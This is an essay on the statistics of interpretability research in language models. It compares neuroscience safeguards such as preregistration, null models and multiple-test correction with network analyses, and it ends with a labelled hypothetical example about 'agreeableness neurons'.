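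Suppose a direction's activation is the sum of two things, the presence of historical dates and of angry dialogue. In an encyclopaedia, dates vary from sentence to sentence and angry dialogue hardly occurs, so the sentences that activate the direction most all contain dates. In a collection of novels, they all contain angry dialogue. Two teams, each using one of these datasets, would give the direction different labels. Each would have excellent examples to support its label, but the label would describe only part of what activates the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and recommended testing a label on several datasets.

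Later work on sparse autoencoders partly answered the criticism. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined texts from the whole range of a feature's activation, not just those that activated it most. Researchers who study traits can still make the original error. Zhang and colleagues inspected the words that activated their features in the texts they had written to contrast the traits, so they could not have seen whether a feature also responded to tax law, for example.

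Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described an illusion that affects interventions. Their simplest case is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output ignores h₁. h₂ could affect the output but is zero for every input, so the network uses only h₃. Suppose researchers patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out h₃. They run the network on x = 1, where the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and replace the component along v with its value at x = 5. This raises it from 1/√2 to 5/√2, which adds 2 to each of the first two units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5.

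The patch changed the output exactly as if the input had been 5, even though h₃ stayed the same. It used the information about x in h₁ to change h₂, which is normally inactive. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone reveals the problem, because neither patch changes the output. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is zero for both inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task that requires the model to work out who receives an object, and in the larger GPT-2 XL, on the recall of facts. They connected it with the puzzle Hase and colleagues had raised about editing, because an edit may also work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use for the fact. They did not reject patching along directions altogether, and gave an example in which it succeeded after earlier analysis of the circuit had pointed to the right place.

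Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. These objections concern how often the problem arises and what to call it, and they do not invalidate the three-unit example.

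The danger is smaller for persona vectors than for Makelov and colleagues' method, which searches for whichever direction changes the output most and can therefore find an inactive pathway. A mean-difference vector contains only what differs between the two sets of texts. In the three-unit network, the difference between inputs of 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), so adding it doesn't change the inactive unit and affects the output through h₃. The vector does include the useless h₁, just as the friendliness vector included length. The risk is greater when researchers push activations into combinations that no text would produce, as Harada and Hamada did when they set 30% of a model's neurons to extreme values at once.

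## Which safeguards carry over from brains to networks

Neuroscientists adopted many of their safeguards against spurious localisation after embarrassments such as finding apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Some of these safeguards work as well or better in artificial networks, but others rely on anatomy that is shared from one brain to the next, and networks have no such shared anatomy. The errors differed from case to case, so the safeguards researchers need depend on which error they are trying to prevent.

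### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures into four types by treating an explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about the real system. An explanation e might be a circuit, a probe or a list of neurons. Its error is

L(e) = average of D(the system's answer, e's answer) over a chosen set of questions,

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Estimation error occurs when researchers judge L from too little data, or when the result depends on arbitrary details such as a random seed. Poor fit, which the paper calls misspecification, means that L is high even for the best explanation of the permitted kind. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations have the same lowest L. The remaining type is a mismatch, in which the researchers measured one thing and made a claim about another.

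Estimation error explains most of what went wrong in the dead salmon study, the "voodoo" correlations and small brain-wide association studies. It also explains the problem with the value neurons, although more trials would not have fixed it.

The brain-wide studies also show that a single place was the wrong kind of explanation for crystallised intelligence. Even the best single connection predicted it far less well than all the connections together did. One-word labels for the anterior cingulate probably fail for the same reason.

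Non-identifiability is clearest in the language models. Researchers could edit a fact in layers where tracing had not found it, and different samples of questions produced different lists of hallucination neurons. The microprocessor study mainly shows a mismatch between measurement and interpretation, since the researchers measured whether a game started and a careless reader would infer a transistor's function from that. The pain dispute involved a mismatch between a z-score and the probability of pain. The friendliness direction did not match its label, because it mostly encoded length.

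The scheme fits lesion network mapping badly. Non-identifiability means that one system has many possible explanations, whereas lesion network mapping gave much the same network for many disorders. Its maps largely measured how well connected each region is, which could be called a mismatch, but that term would then also cover head motion, vague definitions of "selective" and the confusion of decoding with use, which need different remedies. The scheme also has no clear place for selective reporting, which adds bias as well as variance to a result.

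### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | In brains | In networks | Does it carry over? | Error it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for multiple tests | A stricter threshold for more voxels | A stricter threshold for more neurons, layers and traits | Fully, for a fixed list of units | Confounding |
| Separate data for selection and measurement | Choose voxels in some people, measure them in others | Choose neurons on some texts, measure them on others | Partly: new texts are plentiful, but a second training run has no matching neurons | A confound present in both sets of data |
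| Preregistration | Fix coordinates, threshold and analysis before scanning | Fix units, prompts, steering strength and scoring before the run | Partly: a secret trial run is quick and easy | A bad measure, applied as planned |
| Several independent analysts | Many teams analyse the same scans | Many teams analyse the same model | Fully | An assumption that all the analysts share |
| Null models | Shuffled labels, rotated maps, moved lesions | The same idea, plus random weights and partly trained copies | Fully, with more to choose from | Whether the system uses the information |
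| Matched control parts | Lesions of equal size elsewhere, if such patients exist | Random neurons from the same layers with contributions of similar size | Fully, with closer matches | Compensation by other parts |
| Specificity tests | Other tasks, double dissociation | Other traits, other tasks, general ability | Fully, with many more tasks | Alternatives that nobody tested |
| Replication | New people, same coordinates | New training runs, same function | Partly: a function can recur, but a neuron's exact position means nothing in another run | A flaw in the method, repeated each time |

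### What networks make easier

A neuroscientist who wants a control for a stroke patient has to find someone with similar damage elsewhere in the brain, whereas a network researcher can silence a thousand other sets of neurons one at a time and restore the network perfectly after each test. Null models also take little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several of them, such as rotating the activations at one layer, need no more than one run of the network per input.

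The same paper shows the limits of correcting for multiple tests in a network. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and correlated the main patterns of activation in each layer with the sentiment of the sentences. Some correlations reached p < 0.05 although the model had learned nothing. A standard correction should remove these, as it removed the salmon's voxels. But a probe trained on the same random model also did better than guessing, and no correction for multiple tests removes that result, because positive and negative reviews really do use different words.

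Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, combined control lesions with a specificity test. They used the activations of six language models to predict fMRI signals from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. They then zeroed 1% of the parameters that mattered in all three languages and compared this lesion with a random one. The correlation between predicted and actual signals fell by 60%.

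That result alone is weak evidence that these parameters do something brain-like. In one of the models, the lesion raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from about 7 to 3.8 million. A model that can no longer process language will presumably predict anyone's response to a story poorly. The researchers' other lesions are more informative because general damage would not produce the same pattern. When they removed parameters that mattered mainly for one language, the model still worked, but its predictions worsened selectively for native speakers of that language.

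### One model is one subject

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes research that describes a particular model from research that draws conclusions about models in general. If a claim is about one released model, that model is the whole population, and the researchers need more prompts. But a study of one model has a sample of one for the claim that language models have agreeableness neurons, even if it runs a million prompts.

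Suppose researchers measure the effect of silencing some component in k training runs, with n different texts for each run. The standard error of the average effect is

√(σ²(runs)/k + σ²(texts)/(kn)),

where σ(runs) is the spread of the true effect between runs and σ(texts) is the spread between texts. Let these be 4 and 30 points. One run with 900 texts gives √(16 + 1), or 4.1. Using 90,000 texts lowers this only to 4.0, because the texts cannot reduce the first term. Nine runs with 100 texts each, which is again 900 texts, give √(1.8 + 1), or 1.7.

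Few laboratories can afford to train a large model nine times. Trott used the small public Pythia models, which were trained nine times at each of four sizes, and studied attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation over training in how much each model's strongest such head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions in the network varied considerably more. The regular timing is impressive, but attending to the previous token is about the simplest behaviour a head can have, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what the models use them for.

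A neuron's position varies between networks partly because it is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. The label "neuron 4,146 in layer 16" therefore doesn't identify a matching neuron in a separately trained model, whereas the hippocampus is in about the same place in everyone. Cavus and colleagues describe that neuron as persisting across models, but MedGemma is Gemma with further training, so it kept Gemma's numbering. Finding the neuron in both models is more like scanning one person before and after a course of study than like scanning two people.

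Researchers who compare separate training runs need other ways to match parts. Trott proposes matching them by what they do, their absolute or relative depth in the network, when they emerge in training, how they connect with other parts, and their geometry in weight or activation space. Work cited by Hu and colleagues suggests that this can succeed, because a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes even when different components carried it out.

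### The choice of axes

Voxels and the borders of brain regions are partly arbitrary, but they all refer to the same tissue. In a network, researchers can describe the same activations using neurons, directions or the features of a sparse autoencoder, and they often choose by habit. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticises this practice and argues that the choice of level needs a reason. The choice also affects the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites a finding that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Whether a model appears to have an agreeableness feature may therefore depend on the size of the autoencoder.

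Being free to choose any direction also makes it harder to correct for multiple tests. Researchers who test 348,160 neurons can divide the permitted error rate by 348,160, but they can't do this when searching for the best direction, because there are infinitely many candidates. They can instead use a permutation test, as for brain maps, and repeat the entire search each time they shuffle the labels. The test accounts for all the flexibility in that search, but not for other searches they tried and abandoned, which is a reason to fix the analysis plan in advance.

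### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by publishing or filing a dated plan of their hypotheses, analyses and decision rules before they see the results. Psychologists adopted the practice widely after many well-known findings failed to replicate. In research on links between brains and traits, significant preregistered results were still rare in 2024.

Some interpretability researchers now preregister their experiments. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on the automatic scoring of explanations for neurons, preregistered two sets of follow-up experiments and lists the analyses that were not in the plan. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations across models, reports every prediction that failed. If a clear trend misses its preregistered threshold, the paper reports the prediction as failed and gives the size of the trend, so a near miss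 is neither counted as a success nor left out. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), on ablation tests of autoencoder features, recorded predictions in advance for its final experiment. These examples show that preregistration is practical in interpretability, but they don't show how common it is.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, several of them prominent, and found that none included a test that could have refuted its assumptions, though three included a partial check. Five used a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions linking the two. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts aren't rates for the field. They also report finding no dedicated section on such assumptions in a further sample of 30, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so they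 would have missed a section in the main text.

*Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) cites an attempt by one researcher, Raff, to reimplement 255 papers from across machine learning without the original code. He succeeded for 63.5% of them, where success meant that at least 75% of a paper's claims held. Replicating a localisation is a different test, because anyone who repeats a flawed search on the same model will get the same spurious neurons.

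Preregistration is also harder to verify for networks than for brains. A scanning study takes months, so a dated plan is good evidence that the predictions came before the data. An experiment on a small model may take minutes, so a researcher could run it first and then register the result as a prediction. A plan is more convincing if it concerns texts that someone else is withholding or a model that hasn't been released.

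### Several analysts, or thousands of analyses

The study in which 70 teams analysed the same brain scans has a partial counterpart in interpretability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used a preregistered grid of analyses in place of the teams. Each analysis searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The grid varied seven aspects of the search, including the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, and every option came from a published implementation.

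Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different statements, the chance that two random analyses disagree is about

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

which came to 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1%, assigned the behaviour to many components in mainly early layers. The next, with 28.5%, assigned it to a few components in mainly late layers.

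These statements could take nine forms, while the brain-imaging teams only had to say yes or no. In Mahale's coarsest version, which allowed only two statements, 39.5% of pairs disagreed. On average, 20% of the imaging teams gave the minority answer, so at most 32% of pairs disagreed (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The circuit analyses were therefore somewhat less consistent.

Real analysts would probably disagree less, because the grid gives every combination equal weight, whereas researchers tend to use the same popular settings. The study also covers only one small model and one task. With circuit size held fixed, the circuits disagreed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so they weren't arbitrary.

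The measure of success was the most influential choice, but agreeing on one would only have lowered the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference. Researchers who checked their circuit only by repeating the analysis with new seeds would therefore have been wrongly reassured that it was stable.

### Two proposed frameworks

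*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns its four failure types into a sequence of reporting steps:

1. Specify the behaviour, the questions that the explanation should answer, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains in the best explanation.
3. Determine whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and if it doesn't, report the whole set that fits.
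4. Estimate the uncertainty across seeds, datasets, interventions and analysis choices.
5. Compare the result with null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

Hu and colleagues offer principles for moving from one claim to a stronger one. They start from the premise that every result depends on how researchers measured it. Researchers should then treat the unit of explanation, such as the neuron, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode information about a task from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons. The next principles distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses, a part that makes a difference from a part with a known role, and a list of roles from an account of how they fit together. Finally, researchers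 should look for what stays the same across conditions and training runs, and reconsider the unit if it does not. Hu and colleagues want researchers to go through this sequence repeatedly.

The reporting steps are more useful for judging a finished claim, while the principles are more useful for choosing the next experiment. In the work on locating facts in language models, researchers following the reporting steps would have had to say that edits also succeed far from the traced layer. Under the principles, they would have had to propose what operation that layer performs and predict the effect of disturbing it. Vilas and colleagues make a similar suggestion about this case and cite speech research in neuroscience as a precedent. Researchers had long known where the brain processes speech, but they understood the regions involved better only after they had proposed the steps of the computation.

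Neither framework specifies how much evidence is enough. The reporting steps also let researchers choose questions that favour their explanation, as long as they disclose the choice. The claim about pain and the anterior cingulate would have met this requirement if its three rival terms had been declared, although readers would then have known to treat the short list as an assumption. Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics as a more definite minimum standard for claims about small sets of neurons. The diagnostics have fixed thresholds, which are easier to enforce, but these are rules of thumb. Lin and Liu want every causal claim to come with a list of its assumptions, but they admit that such lists could become boilerplate.

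### Three objections

Better methods can fix some faults that statistical tests can't. For example, copying an activation from a real input avoids much of the damage that zeroing causes. Some researchers expect better methods to make a statistical framework unnecessary, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one case at a time. Better methods also can't help researchers choose between explanations that fit the same evidence equally well, unless they supply new evidence.

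A vector's usefulness does not establish that a function has been localised correctly, since an edit can succeed in a part of the model where the fact is not stored. Some argue that usefulness is the real test, because people who use a vector to make a model less sycophantic without side effects may not care whether the model itself relies on that direction. This is a fair reason to use the vector, but claims of usefulness also need controls, as the blackmail test with the vector about shelves showed.

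A third objection is that strict standards would stifle exploration, because researchers who had to rule out every alternative before mentioning an interesting neuron would find fewer of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses, which seems right as long as the results are still labelled as hypotheses. But once researchers have called some units "hallucination neurons", later readers may mistake the hypothesis for a finding. A long exemption is also harder to justify for networks than for brains, because a follow-up test may need only new prompts and some computing time.

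### Twelve neurons for agreeableness

Suppose researchers claim that 12 neurons in a language model encode agreeableness. They gave the model 200 agreeable and 200 disagreeable texts, correlated the activation of each of its 458,752 neurons with the label, and kept the 12 with the highest correlations. All the results below are invented.

1. **Correction for multiple tests.** An overall error rate of 5% requires p < 0.00000011 for each neuron, or a correlation of about 0.26 with 400 texts. All 12 neurons pass easily, but so do 9,000 others. The researchers can say that these neurons respond differently to the two sets of texts, as many others do.

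2. **Separate data.** A classifier that uses the 12 neurons is right for 94% of the original texts and 81% of 400 new ones by other writers. Something that accompanies agreeableness can therefore be read from the neurons in new texts. It could be length, because the agreeable texts are longer in both sets.

3. **Preregistration.** The researchers register a prediction that the classifier will be right for at least 70% of a further set of texts, matched for length, which a colleague is holding back. It scores 74%. They can now claim that the neurons carry information related to agreeableness beyond the length of the text.

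4. **Several independent analysts.** Five other teams receive the same model and the original texts, and each selects its own 12 neurons. Two lists typically share three neurons, yet every list scores between 72% and 76% on the matched texts. The word "these" in the announcement has lost its force, and the claim becomes that many small sets of neurons carry the information, including this one.

5. **Null models.** The researchers repeat the whole selection in 99 copies of the network with random weights. The selected neurons in these copies score 66% on average, and two copies reach 74% or more, so p = 3/100. Training made the information somewhat easier to read from a few neurons, but it accounts for only about 8 of the 24 percentage points above guessing. Nothing so far shows that the model uses the information.

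6. **Matched control parts.** Silencing the 12 neurons lowers the agreeableness of the model's own answers from 70 to 64 on a 100-point scale. Of 999 random sets matched for layer and size of contribution, seven lower it by at least as much (p = 8/1,000). Silencing the other teams' sets lowers it by between 4 and 7 points. The researchers may say that the neurons belong to a larger group that helps to make the answers agreeable.

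7. **Specificity tests.** Silencing the neurons leaves mathematics and the other four Big Five traits almost unchanged, but a score for polite wording falls by 15 points. When the model has to choose between helping and refusing a colleague, with no wording to judge, its choices stay the same. The claim now has to be about politeness. The neurons contribute to polite wording, which the judge had counted as agreeableness.

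8. **Replication.** The researchers obtain five more training runs of the same model. They can't look up the same 12 neurons, so they repeat the selection and the tests. In four of the five runs they find a small set, usually in the middle layers, that affects polite wording in the same way. The strongest claim they can make is that models trained in this way tend to have neurons that contribute to polite wording, and that these 12 are among those in the original model.
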